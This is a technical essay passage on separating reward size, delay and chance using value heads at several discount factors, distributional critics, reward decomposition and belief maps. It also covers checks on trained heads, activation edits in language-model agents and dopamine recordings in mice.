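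Agreement along a large enough set of directions also determines the joint distribution, under a condition on the moments. *Weak convergence from projected laws on a positive-measure set of directions* (2026) traces this result to Cuesta-Albertos, Fraiman and Ransford. With rewards at three delays, the set has to cover some area on the sphere of directions, but the discount factors trace only a curve. With rewards at just two delays, the directions form a circle and a range of discount factors covers an arc of it, so three delays are the fewest at which this problem appears.

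The gap between unknowns and equations widens as the number of delays grows. With rewards at three delays, the variance of the return gives five equations for six unknown variances and covariances. With eleven delays, it gives 21 equations for 66 unknowns.

What does help is predicting the returns at different discount factors jointly, so that the critic learns which returns occur on the same run. For two discount factors γ and δ, the covariance between the two returns is larger for the linked rewards than for the separate ones by

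$$0.25(\gamma - \delta)^2$$

which is positive unless the discount factors are equal. With 0 and 1, for example, the covariance between the immediate reward and the total is 1.25 for the linked rewards and 1 for the separate ones. With 0.9 and 0.99, the difference is only 0.002, far too small to detect in a learned critic.

Moghimi and colleagues mention joint prediction as future work and note that it needs its own training. *Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies the general task of predicting several returns jointly, mainly returns from different reward signals. Debes and Tuytelaars also allow a different discount factor for each return. They prove that their recommended method converges when all the returns share a discount factor. For more general discounting, they prove convergence only for a variant that can give biased corrections when it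 learns from single steps, and they leave open whether a practical method can avoid this bias and still provably converge.

### One value for each source of reward

A designer can find out where reward comes from by keeping the sources separate during training, which is called reward decomposition. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), the designer sorts the rewards into types, and the agent observes a separate amount for each type on every step. The critic learns one Q-value per type, and these add up to the ordinary Q-value.

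The outputs can share most of a network. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes them as separate heads on shared lower layers, and reports that an agent in a driving simulation learned about as well with the separate heads as without them.

For the delivery robot five steps from both dropping off a parcel and hitting a wall, the heads at γ = 0.9 would output 5.90 for deliveries and −5.90 for collisions, which sum to 0. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Reward Difference Explanations, a method that compares two actions by subtracting their Q-values separately for each reward type. Comparing the robot's route with standing still in this way would show that the route leads to both a delivery and a collision, even though the two totals are equal.

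All the heads must evaluate the policy the agent follows, just as heads at different discount factors do. Suppose the robot can deliver to only one of two houses, each one step away and worth 10. If each head assumes the robot will choose that head's own house, both output 9 at γ = 0.9, and their sum is 18, twice the discounted value the robot can get.

Reward decomposition doesn't separate reward size from delay, because each head still outputs a single value. The designer also has to choose the reward types in advance, and a head for all deliveries can't show which house the robot is heading for. *TalkToAgent* (2025) reduces the designer's work by having a language model rewrite the reward function's code to return each component. It also splits the Q-value by time, which shows when the rewards are due. Using a few discount factors for each reward type would provide some of the same timing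 information.

Some recent critics have separate outputs for other reasons. *VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot's critic one value for each subgoal of a long task and trains all of them on every step of experience. The researchers found that the extra training signals helped the critic learn, even when the policy used only the value for the final subgoal. For each subgoal, the robot gets a reward of −1 per step until it completes the subgoal, and then a small bonus. A low value therefore points to the subgoal that is holding the robot up, but doesn't show whether the robot will be slow to complete it or may never complete it.

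Decomposition can also be combined with a distributional critic. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) presents MD3QN, an algorithm that learns the joint distribution of returns from several reward sources. That distribution could show, for example, whether the robot's collisions happen on the same runs as its deliveries.

### Belief maps

A belief map shows which states the agent expects to pass through. For each state and action, *What Did You Think Would Happen?* defines it as the discounted expected visits to every state-action pair. It is a kind of successor representation, but the agent learns it alongside the Q-values from the same experience:

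$$\mathbf{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s',a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$ is the map, $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a map with 1 for the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The rule is the Q-learning update with $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$, which marks the current visit, in place of the reward.

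Because the updates match, the Q-value equals the sum of the map's entries, each multiplied by the reward for its state-action pair. Yau and colleagues prove that this holds throughout training if the map and the Q-values both start at zero and the reward depends only on the current state and action. The sum and the Q-value then both start at zero, and each update changes them by the same amount.

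Suppose an agent moves from a starting state to a goal worth 10, where the episode ends, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. After the first run, the goal's Q-value is 1 and its map has an entry of 0.1 for itself. On the second run, the starting state's Q-value rises from 0 to 0.09, and its map gains an entry of 0.009 for the goal. Multiplying that entry by 10 gives 0.09, which matches the Q-value. The starting state's Q-value and map entry are still far from their final values of 9 and 0.9, but the map correctly accounts for what the critic has learned so far. A simulation would show the agent reaching the goal every time, so it wouldn't explain the low Q-value.

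The map can also separate chance from size when different outcomes occur in different states. At γ = 0.9, a certain reward of 10 at delay 5 gives an entry of 0.590 for a state worth 10, while the long shot gives an entry of 0.0059 for a state worth 1,000. But an entry of 0.590 could mean either a certain visit in five steps or a 59 per cent chance of a visit now. A second map at another discount factor would distinguish these two cases if the agent visits the state at most once and always after the same delay.

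Like the profile, the map contains only averages. If the agent visits each of two rewarding states on half its runs, the map doesn't show whether it visits exactly one of them on every run, or both on half its runs and neither on the rest. If the size of the reward within a state varies, the map reflects only the average.

The size of the maps limits their use in practice. The pole-balancing task has 162 coarse states and two actions, which makes 324 state-action pairs. A full table holds a map with 324 entries for each pair, or about 105,000 numbers in place of 324 Q-values. A neural network can approximate the table, but the proof of consistency then fails because the network's starting weights are random. Yau and colleagues found that the maps were still informative in small tasks. Towers and colleagues object that nobody has shown that methods of this kind scale to complex environments.

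### Which reading answers which question

The table assumes that every output is accurate and evaluates the same policy.

| Question | Reading that can answer it | Condition or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the reward, and when is it due? | Values at two discount factors | One reward with a fixed delay; gives only the average size |
| Is the reward certain, or a gamble on a larger one? | Return distribution | Needs a second discount factor to give the delay |
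| Is it the size or the timing that varies? | Return distributions at several discount factors | At most one reward per run |
| Do early rewards make later ones more likely? | Joint distribution of returns at several discount factors | Hard to train; close discount factors reveal little |
| Do gains and losses cancel on the same step? | One value per source of reward | The designer must record the amounts before adding them |
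| Which goal supplies the reward? | One value per source, with a separate source for each goal | Doesn't separate size, delay and chance |
| Which states does the agent expect to visit? | Belief map | Doesn't show which visits happen on the same run |

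## Training the extra value heads and checking what they report

The formulas for separating reward size from delay assume that every head is accurate and estimates values for the same policy. Trained heads may meet neither condition, and the two-value formula will still produce a plausible size and delay from their outputs. Most of the work is therefore making a few choices before training and running some checks afterwards.

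### Deciding whose expectation to read

To get values at additional discount factors, researchers can train extra heads together with the agent, fit heads to the trained critic afterward, or train a separate network on recordings of the agent's runs. These methods may produce similar outputs, but the outputs support different conclusions.

| Source of the extra values | What they describe | Main weakness |
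|---|---|---|
| Heads trained with the agent | What the agent's own training taught the network about other discount factors | They can change the agent |
| Heads fitted later to the critic's frozen features | What a simple head can extract from the critic's internal description of a state | Each head is a new predictor |
| A separate network trained on recorded runs | What the policy earns in the environment of the recordings | It shows nothing about the critic |

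Heads trained with the agent come closest to showing what it has learned to predict, because they learn from the same experience at the same time. Fedus and colleagues train ten such heads with little extra computation. But learning at several discount factors also changes the layers the heads share with the agent, and so changes the agent itself. With the extra heads, the average score of Rainbow, the agent they started from, rose from about 11,800 to 65,000 on the Atari game Seaquest and fell from about 21,600 to 900 on Private Eye. Each average covers only three training runs, so chance probably accounts for some of the difference. Still, an agent with extra heads may learn different predictions from one without them.

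Even if a designer stops the extra heads' errors from reaching the shared layers, the heads may still affect what the agent learns through replay. Rainbow replays past experiences more often when the critic predicted them badly, and Fedus and colleagues set this priority by averaging the errors of all the heads, so the extra heads influence which experiences the agent learns from. With this kind of replay, a multi-horizon agent did worse in four of ten games. In preliminary results, it worked better to use only the error at the largest discount factor, the one the agent acted on.

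If the agent already exists, the researcher has to add the heads later, by freezing the critic's shared layers and training a new head on top of them at, say, γ = 0.99. The original critic never predicted anything at 0.99, so the new head has no earlier prediction to recover. I think a successful late head therefore shows only that the critic's features contain enough information to predict the value at 0.99.

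A flexible enough head could work out delays from details of the scene that the critic doesn't use, so a single layer is safer than a deep network. Fitting the same kind of head to an untrained network is another useful check. If that works equally well, the result doesn't depend on the critic's training. When a head attached to a late layer fails, the result is harder to interpret. At γ = 0.9, the critic's training target is the same for a reward of 10 in five steps as for a reward of 5.90 now, so training does little to make the last layers distinguish the two, even if earlier layers do.

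Late heads also learn from whatever data the researcher supplies. In the earlier case where a designer removes a reward after training, a head fitted to new runs would learn to output 0, which would hide the false prediction the researcher was looking for. Fitting the head to the agent's stored training data avoids this, if that data is still available.

Training a control head is a safeguard that takes little extra compute. This head uses the critic's original γ and is trained in exactly the same way as the other extra heads. If the critic outputs 5.90 in some state and the control head outputs 7, the extra heads describe a different predictor from the critic. Agreement is weaker evidence that they describe the critic, since it covers only one discount factor. The belief maps in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* allow a stricter check because they must reproduce the Q-value itself. The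 researchers confirmed numerically that the maps did so in each of their environments.

### Keeping every head on one policy

A head's training target includes the value of the next state, so it depends on which action the head assumes the agent will take there. In standard Q-learning, the head at discount factor $\gamma_k$ has the target

$$r + \gamma_k \max_{a'} Q_k(s', a')$$

where the maximum is over the head's own outputs. To read what the agent expects, the head should instead average over the agent's policy π:

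$$r + \gamma_k \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_k(s', a')$$

If the policy involves no chance, the sum reduces to the Q-value of the one action the agent would take.

The two targets differ when the highest-valued action differs between heads. This caused the error in the earlier choice between 5 at delay 1 and 10 at delay 8. The agent takes the 5, but the head at 0.99 outputs 9.23, the value of waiting for the 10.

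Using the Q-values of the action the agent actually takes avoids this problem at the moment of choice, but not one step earlier. The values there are 4.05 and 9.13, and the formula gives a reward of 9.95 at delay 8.5, because the 0.99 head's estimate of the next state is based on the wrong choice.

The same mistake can suggest a penalty that the agent will never receive. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch pays 10 at once and the right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 12.50 at γ = 0.5 but only 4.50 at γ = 0.9, so an agent acting on γ = 0.9 goes left. If each head's value assumes the best branch at its own γ, the heads output 12.50 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.9. A drop in value as γ rises would normally indicate a later penalty, but this agent goes left and receives only the 10.

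Every head in Samiei and colleagues' agent averages over the agent's policy, which is based on a weighted mixture of the heads. *Q(γ_H)* (Albelaihi and Altahhan, 2026) also uses a mixture to choose actions, but each of its heads maximises over its own outputs. That is reasonable for learning well when rewards are delayed, and on MountainCar its agent needed 6.0 per cent fewer steps over training than the best agent with a fixed discount factor. But the heads' values don't all correspond to what the agent will do, so they can't safely be used in the two-value formula.

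Fedus and colleagues don't make clear which kind of target they use. Their equations take the next action from a single policy, but their text refers to standard Q-learning, and they never write out the target for each head. This ambiguity doesn't affect the scores they report, but anyone who reuses the network to read delays should first check the code to see which target it uses.

Two other details can bring in a different policy:

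- **Exploration.** Agents often take random actions during training. If 5 per cent of actions are random, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one in 20 steps. Heads that average over this behaviour describe the exploring agent, and may be wrong about the same agent with exploration switched off.
- **Stored runs.** The Atari agents that Fedus and colleagues train add up three steps of recorded rewards before using an estimate. An older version of the policy may have chosen those actions.

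For heads that maximise separately, a quick test is to count the states in which their highest-valued actions differ. If every head's highest-valued action matches the agent's action in every state it visits, maximising separately does no harm.

### Choosing the discount factors

Suppose the two heads have relative errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, so that they output $V_1(1+e_1)$ and $V_2(1+e_2)$. Putting these into the two-value formula changes the calculated delay by

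$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln(1+e_1) - \ln(1+e_2)}{\ln(\gamma_1/\gamma_2)}$$

The result does not depend on the true reward size or delay. Equal relative errors cancel, and opposite errors distort the result more when the discount factors are close together.

If one head is 5 per cent too high and the other 5 per cent too low, the numerator is about 0.1. The calculated delay is then off by about 1 step with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, and by about 20 steps with 0.99 and 0.995. With the second pair, a reward of 10 at delay 5 could appear as 11.60 at delay 24.9, or as 8.60 at delay −14.9, which is at least recognizable as an error because the delay is negative.

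This seems to favour discount factors that are as far apart as possible, but a low one may make the value too small to measure. A reward of 10 at delay 15 is worth only 0.005 at γ = 0.6, and a neural network's ordinary error can easily be larger than that. In the table, the head at 0.99 is exact and the other is off by 0.05.

| Lower γ | Value of 10 at delay 15 | Calculated delay if the head is 0.05 too high | If it is 0.05 too low |
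|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.005 | 10.1 | None, because the output is negative |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.06 | 14.7 | 15.3 |
| 0.98 | 7.39 | 14.3 | 15.7 |

There is a formula for the best compromise. A small absolute error ε in the lower head shifts the calculated delay by about ε divided by $V_1 \ln(\gamma_2/\gamma_1)$. Since $V_1$ is proportional to $\gamma_1^t$, the shift is smallest when $\gamma_1^t \ln(\gamma_2/\gamma_1)$ is largest, which happens at

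$$\gamma_1 = \gamma_2\, e^{-1/t}$$

With the upper head at 0.99, this gives 0.81 for a delay of 5, 0.93 for a delay of 15 and 0.98 for a delay of 100. (The formula ignores errors in the upper head, which would favour a slightly wider gap.)

When the delay could be almost anything, it makes sense to spread the heads across different horizons. In their experiments on sparse rewards, Samiei and colleagues use ten discount factors, nine with horizons that double from 2 steps to 512 and a last one equal to 1. If neighbouring heads have opposite errors of 5 per cent, the delay calculated from them is off by about a fifth of the shorter horizon, or 13 steps for horizons of 64 and 128. An error of 13 steps is tolerable for a reward 100 steps away but too large for one 5 steps away, where a pair with shorter horizons does better.

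Training also limits how high γ can go. Fedus and colleagues stop at 0.99 because learning can become unstable as γ approaches 1.

### Allowing for changes to rewards and values

Designers often alter rewards or values to make training easier. The heads' outputs then reflect the altered numbers, so the reader has to reverse the changes where possible. The table shows how some common changes affect the readings for a reward of 10 at delay 5.

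| Change | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 | Calculated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.90 | 9.51 | 10 at delay 5 |
| Cut every reward above 1 down to 1 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1 at delay 5 |
| Output the square root of the value | 2.43 | 3.08 | 3.16 at delay 2.5 |
| Add 0.1 to every reward, in a task with no end | 6.90 | 19.51 | 21.8 at delay 10.9 |
| End half the runs before the reward arrives | 2.95 | 4.75 | 5 at delay 5 |

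Reward clipping, which is common in Atari agents, permanently discards the reward's size. It can also distort the delay if there are several rewards. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives at delay 2 and a reward of 100 at delay 10. At γ = 0.9, the value-weighted mean delay is 9.8 steps before clipping and 4.4 after it, because clipping makes the two rewards equal.

A limit on the critic's output can be just as misleading. The Atari agents in Fedus and colleagues' experiments have distributional critics that can't output a return above 10. A steady reward of 1 per step should be worth 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, but both heads would output 10. Applying the formula to these outputs would give a single reward of 10 on the current step. This failure shows up as several heads stuck at the same maximum, and giving heads with higher discount factors a wider range fixes it.

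If each head has its own normalisation, the outputs are divided by different numbers, which changes both the calculated reward size and the delay, whereas a shared divisor changes only the size. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, an uncorrected factor of two between the heads shifts the calculated delay by 7.3 steps. Converting all outputs back to the original reward units before using the formula prevents these errors.

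In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value by c/(1 − γ), so the reader can subtract that amount from each head's output. If episodes end, the correction depends on their expected length, and the constant may also change the agent's behaviour by making long episodes more or less rewarding.

Time limits cause problems when the critic can't observe how much time remains. In one of Samiei and colleagues' tasks, a jackpot of 36 points disappears after 2,116 steps, but the state consists only of the agent's position and orientation. The critic has to give the same value to a square near the jackpot whether or not it is still there. If the jackpot is five steps away on half the visits and gone on the other half, accurate heads would indicate 18 points at a delay of five steps, an outcome that never occurs. Adding the remaining time to the state would fix this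 but would require training a different critic.

### Checking the heads

The most direct check is to run the policy from many states and compare each head's value with the returns that follow. The researcher can calculate the returns for every discount factor from the same reward log, but the runs have to be long enough that any rewards left out would carry little weight. A reward's weight falls below 1 per cent after 44 steps at γ = 0.9, but only after 459 steps at γ = 0.99. Comparing the ratio of the two values with the ratio of the average returns is also useful, because the calculated delay depends only on the ratio of the values.

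A mismatch between the heads' outputs and the returns can mean that a head is poor or that the critic has learned something false. If the designer has removed a reward of 10 but heads trained with the agent still output 5.90 and 9.51, their errors are consistent with the same missing reward. This suggests that they all learned the same false prediction. If only one head fails to match the returns, the problem is more likely in that head.

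Another check is to apply the earlier one-step formula, $m_0 = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, to each head, since every head should imply the same reward on the current step. In the choice between 5 and 10, the agent moves to a state where it will collect 5 immediately, and the true reward for that move is 0. If each head learns the value of the policy that is best under its own discount, the head at 0.9 correctly implies a reward of 4.50 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, but the head at 0.99 implies 9.23 − 0.99 × 5 = 4.28. The check can therefore reveal heads that value different policies as well as heads that are inaccurate.

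Heads with different discount factors should give different values even when they are all accurate, so the gap between them doesn't measure their error. For a guaranteed reward of 10 at delay 5, perfect heads at 0.70 and 0.99 output 1.68 and 9.51. Albelaihi and Altahhan use the difference between the highest and lowest head as a sign of uncertainty, and find that it grows as their agent learns. A better guide to how far to trust the heads is the disagreement among several trained at the same discount factor from different random starting weights.

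The researcher could test the size and delay readings directly by adding corridors to the environment, each with one reward of known size at a known distance, and leaving some combinations of size and distance out of training. Corridors with rewards of 5.90 at no delay, 10 at delay 5 and 16.94 at delay 10 are especially useful, because a critic at γ = 0.9 gives all three the same value.

The corridors should be designed so that a head can't succeed by using a simpler cue, such as the straight-line distance to a visible coin. Some should contain detours that make a nearby coin slow to reach. Even then, good readings in the corridors don't guarantee good readings elsewhere, since the network may process ordinary states quite differently.

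Finally, the researcher can leave one trained head out of the calculation and predict its output from the others. If the heads at 0.9 and 0.99 imply a reward of 10 at delay 5, a head at 0.5 should output 0.31. A much higher output means either that the values combine several rewards or that a head is wrong. The corridors help separate these explanations because each contains a single reward. If the prediction holds there but fails in an ordinary state, several rewards are the more likely reason.

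### Testing whether the agent uses the information

Accurate heads show that the network contains information about size and delay, but not that this information affects what the agent does. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested for this gap in three language models acting as agents (GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Qwen2.5). The models moved around a 5 × 5 grid with hidden obstacles and shopped on WebShop, a simulated website.

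These agents have no critic, so the researchers fitted linear readouts to the models' activations from just before each action. This is similar to fitting heads later to frozen features. In the grid, the readout predicted the shortest distance to the goal after each possible move, given the obstacles seen so far. In WebShop, it predicted which of two products would lead to the higher final reward. The researchers estimated those rewards by running the model 40 times from each choice.

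| Task and model | Readout right, action wrong | Action right, readout wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, three models | 34.2 to 58.3 per cent of states | 0.1 to 1.8 per cent |
| WebShop, three models | 39.8 to 43.9 per cent of states | 8.3 to 12.7 per cent |

The models often chose a worse action when their activations contained enough information to identify a better one. In the grid task, though, the readout learned the length of the best path, not the outcome of the model's own policy, and the model may never have calculated that length. The grid result therefore doesn't show that a model ignored its own prediction. The WebShop target is closer to an ordinary Q-value because it follows the model's policy. But it was estimated from only 40 noisy samples per choice, so some of the supposedly wrong actions were probably as good as the alternatives.

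Luo and colleagues then edited the activations to see whether the models' actions would change. Shifting the activations along the readout's direction by enough to change the predicted value had little effect. A second kind of edit, called Natural Value Transport, worked more consistently. For the grid, they compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked, and learned how the activations changed along with the predicted distances. Adding the learned change in later layers made the models more likely to choose the action that was best according to the readout. Random edits of the same strength, and edits that scrambled the learned relationship, did not consistently have this effect.

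Applying the edits throughout a task also improved the results. The success rate in the grid rose from 14 to 30 per cent for the smaller Qwen model, from 59 to 68 per cent for the larger one and from 58 to 64 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. Each figure comes from 100 maps, so the smaller gains are uncertain. The controller also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the grid with the best valid move according to the readout, which may explain part of the gain. WebShop rewards rose for all three models, most for the larger Qwen model, from 0.358 to 0.452.

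A similar experiment could test whether a reinforcement learning agent uses the size and delay that its extra heads report. Editing an extra head's output would show nothing if the agent acts on a different head, so the edit has to change the shared layers that feed both heads.

Take the agent that acts on γ = 0.9 and slightly prefers 5 at delay 1, worth 4.50, to 10 at delay 8, worth 4.30. The researcher could edit the activations so that the extra heads report a different later reward:

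| Reported later reward after the edit | Value at γ = 0.9 | Expected choice if the agent uses the information |
|---|---|---|
| 10 at delay 7 | 4.78 | Switches to the later reward |
| 11 at delay 8 | 4.74 | Switches to the later reward |
| 11.11 at delay 9 | 4.30 | Keeps the earlier reward |

If the choices match the table, and random edits of the same strength have no such effect, the activations that carry the size and delay readings also influence the action. The edit to 11.11 at delay 9 is a useful control because it changes both readings but not the discounted value. An agent that switched after that edit would be responding to something other than the value at γ = 0.9. To keep the edits realistic, the researcher could learn them from pairs of planted corridors that differ only in reward size or only in delay.

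## Experiments with simulated agents, Atari players and mice

An experiment must vary both reward size and delay to show that extra discount factors separate the two. When every reward has the same size, a single value at a known discount factor gives the delay. The simulations below vary both, but the main mouse recordings vary only the delay, and the Atari agents learn from clipped rewards, which are all the same size.

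### Reporting when an unknown reward will arrive

In the 2023 preprint of their paper, Masset and colleagues simulate an agent on a track of 15 states. A cue marks the first state, and one reward lies somewhere along the track. The reward's size and position change only between episodes. In each episode, the agent learns the value of the cue by temporal-difference learning, using one, two or three discount factors. A neural network then receives only those values and has to predict when the reward will arrive, whatever its size.

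The network learns by policy gradient, which makes an answer more likely if it earns a reward. Here, the network earns a reward for a correct report. The researchers train it for 1,000 episodes and test it on 100 more, and they repeat the procedure with three networks. The network can separate the delay from the size when it has two or three discount factors, but it can't always be right with only one. Its precision depends on how many discount factors it has.

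Suppose reward sizes are whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the network receives a value of 5.90 at γ = 0.9 that could be off by 2 per cent. Three rewards fit: 8 at delay 3, 9 at delay 4 and 10 at delay 5. Their values at γ = 0.99 are 7.76, 8.65 and 9.51, so the network can tell which is right even if this second value is rough.

The 2 per cent matters because whole-number sizes from 1 to 10 and delays from 1 to 15 make 150 combinations, and at γ = 0.99 no two have exactly the same value. With enough training, a network given exact values could therefore memorise the delay for each one and seem to separate size from delay using a single discount factor. At γ = 0.9 it would still fail sometimes, because a reward of 9 at any delay has exactly the same value as a reward of 10 one step later. Adding noise to the values, or letting the sizes vary continuously, prevents this memorisation.

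The network trains only on episodes with one guaranteed reward, so it would presumably output a single delay for a steady income too, just as the two-value formula does. It also learns from correct answers supplied by someone else. The simulation therefore shows that the values contain the delay, but an agent with the same values might never use it.

Two of the other simulations use the distinction between reward size and delay. In one, the network must output the cue's value under hyperbolic discounting, where a reward of size R at delay t is worth R/(1 + 0.9t). Rewards of 5.90 now, 10 at delay 5 and 16.94 at delay 10 have hyperbolic values of 5.90, 1.82 and 1.69. All three have the same discounted value of 5.90 at γ = 0.9, so a network that receives only that value must give the same output for each. A network that receives values for several discount factors outputs the hyperbolic value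 reliably.

The other simulation is a maze with two forks, which the agent must learn from little experience. Most states give a small random reward between −0.5 and 0.5, and the better branches lead to guaranteed rewards of 1. At one fork, the guaranteed rewards are far away, and only a high discount factor gives them enough weight. At the other, a guaranteed reward is close, and a low discount factor works better because it gives little weight to the random rewards further on. The agent made the best choice 83 per cent of the time with one discount factor and 94 per cent with two. Masset and colleagues attribute the gain to the two-factor agent's ability to judge how far away the important rewards are. That explanation is plausible, but the 94 per cent is the rate of best choices and doesn't measure how accurately the agent judged delay.

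### Reading the delay before learning has finished

Another simulation tests the earlier claim that a reader can get the delay from a critic that is still learning, if its heads start from similar estimates and learn in similar ways. It varies the delay and the number of runs the agent has learned from. With several discount factors, the network can still recover the delay.

It is possible to derive why this works on a track with one reward. Let U be a state's estimate divided by γᵏ, where k is the number of steps from that state to the reward. For every state before the reward, the temporal-difference update becomes

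$$U(s) \leftarrow U(s) + \alpha\left[U(s') - U(s)\right]$$

and γ has disappeared. If all the estimates start at 0, U therefore grows at the same rate in every head. For a reward of size r at delay t, the cue's estimate after n runs is

$$V_n = \gamma^t r \times \Pr[\text{at least } t+1 \text{ successes in } n \text{ tries}]$$

where each try succeeds with probability α, the step size. The probability is the same at every discount factor, so it cancels when the reader divides one value by another.

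The table applies this to a reward of 10 at delay 5, with α = 0.1. The last column gives the results when every estimate in both heads starts at 1 instead of 0.

| Runs | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 | Calculated reward | Calculated delay if estimates start at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | None | 1.0 or less |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 at delay 5 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 2.27 | 3.65 | 3.84 at delay 5 | 4.8 |
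| 200 | 5.90 | 9.51 | 10 at delay 5 | 5.0 |

For the first five runs, the reward doesn't affect the cue's value, because value updates move back only one state per run. By run 20 the ratio is correct, although both values are so small that a little noise would distort it. The calculated reward size stays wrong for much longer. A reader who sees values of 2.27 and 3.65 can conclude that the delay is 5, but can't tell whether the critic has partly learned a reward of 10 or fully learned one of 3.84.

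Starting both heads at the same level isn't enough if that level is above 0, as the last column shows. Unequal learning rates cause much larger errors. If the head at 0.99 has a step size of 0.05 while the other keeps 0.1, the calculated delay after 50 runs is about −19 steps. Value heads on a shared neural network aren't guaranteed to learn at equal rates, so I would not trust a delay reading from early in training without checking how the heads were progressing.

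### Discount factors in dopamine neurons

Many neuroscientists believe that dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal the temporal-difference error, the term in square brackets in the critic's update. When an unexpected cue predicts a reward, that error is roughly the discounted value of the reward. A neuron's response to the cue can therefore be treated as the output of a value head, and neurons with different discount factors would resemble a critic with several heads.

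Masset and colleagues looked for such differences in mice. Each mouse smelled one of four odours, which signalled that water would arrive in 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. A green screen came on 1.25 seconds before the odour to make the odour's timing less surprising. The mice began to lick later when the odour signalled a longer wait, which shows that they had learned the delays. The researchers used a light-based test to confirm that 78 of the neurons they recorded were dopamine neurons, and analysed the 50 that responded strongly enough to the odours and met their other criteria.

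All the neurons' responses fell as the delay grew, but at very different rates. An exponential curve fitted the responses slightly better than a hyperbolic one, and the discount factors averaged 0.56 per second with a standard deviation of 0.21. The next table gives the weight a reward would have at each delay for a neuron with the average discount factor and for neurons one standard deviation above and below it.

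| Discount factor per second | 0.6 s | 1.5 s | 3.75 s | 9.375 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.004 |
| 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The columns have different patterns, which a decoder can use. The researchers arranged the neurons' discount weights into a matrix, computed its approximate inverse from half of the trials, and applied this to the responses in the other half to get a distribution over possible reward times. The decoder needed no training on the correct delays, which makes this test stricter than the one in the simulation.

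The decoded times were close to the true ones, but not when the researchers shuffled which response belonged to which neuron. They also compared the decoder with one that gave every neuron the same discount factor. The full range of discount factors did better at 1.5, 3.75 and 9.375 seconds, although the evidence at 3.75 seconds was much weaker (P = 0.0135) than at the other two. At 0.6 seconds the one-tailed test gave P = 1, so the single discount factor did at least as well there.

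The mouse experiment doesn't test whether the neurons separate reward delay from reward size. The odours signalled different delays, and the study describes no change in the amount of water. The decoder also rescales its output into a probability distribution, which discards information about reward size. The mathematics implies that the same method should work for rewards of different sizes, but these recordings can't confirm it.

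### The same neurons on a virtual track

A neuron's discount factor is useful to a decoder only if it stays the same across situations. Masset and colleagues tested whether it does with a second task, in which mice watched a virtual corridor move past and received a reward after about 7.35 seconds. They recorded 90 dopamine neurons. As the reward approached, activity rose significantly in 53 of them and fell significantly in 32.

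Different discount factors can explain why activity rises in some neurons and falls in others. If the mouse is approaching a single reward and value is discounted at γ = 0.9, the value of its position rises by a factor of 1/0.9 on every step. A neuron with a discount factor of 0.9 then has zero error throughout. A neuron with a discount factor of 0.95 has an error of 0.95/0.9 − 1, or about 6 per cent of the current value, so its error grows as the value grows. At 0.85 the error is about −6 per cent of the current value, so activity falls as the value grows.

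The researchers fitted a model of this kind, with one value curve for all the neurons and a separate discount factor for each. They had recordings of 43 neurons from both tasks on the same day. The discount factors from the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45, and the researchers could use those from the virtual corridor to decode the delays of 1.5 seconds and more in the odour task. They conclude that the discount factor, or at least its rank among neurons, is a property of the neuron. The correlation is only moderate, however. Variation in one task accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other, and the rest may come from noisy estimates or from real changes between tasks.

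The fit also doesn't show how closely the neurons resemble a critic with several value heads. Each head in such a critic has its own values and learns from its own errors, whereas the model gives all the neurons a common value curve. A second model gave similar results with neurons in separate circuits that share only an expectation of when the reward will come.

Other laboratories have found different time horizons in dopamine signals. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that signals in three parts of the rat striatum, a region that receives input from dopamine neurons, discount future rewards at different rates, most slowly in the ventral part and fastest in the dorsolateral part. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* gives examples of two presumed dopamine neurons in monkeys. The best-fitting discount factor was 0.66 for one and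 0, which counts only the immediate reward, for the other.

### Size and delay in the same cell

In earlier recording studies, researchers treated a dopamine neuron's response as one quantity that combines reward size and delay. The review *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* describes experiments in which Roesch and colleagues recorded neurons in rats. The dopamine neurons responded to both reward size and delay, and the two responses were highly correlated. Some neurons in the ventral striatum also responded to both, but the overall correlation there was low. The review also reports that Kobayashi and Schultz found that dopamine neurons in monkeys responded to reward size and tracked discounted value as the delay grew.

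Reward probability seems to be combined with size and delay in the same value. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that dopamine responses don't distinguish the probability of a reward from its size when the expected value is the same. An ordinary critic can't distinguish them in that case either.

These findings are compatible with the results in mice. A neuron with one discount factor should respond to size and delay as a single quantity, just as one value head does. The information that separates them is in the comparison between neurons. This would be true even if single neurons discounted hyperbolically, as Kobayashi and Schultz concluded. With a response of r/(1 + kt) and a different k in each neuron, the size r still cancels from the ratio of two responses. (Masset and colleagues suspect that the hyperbolic shape came from using unannounced rewards as the case of zero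 delay, since surprise makes the response to those unusually large.)

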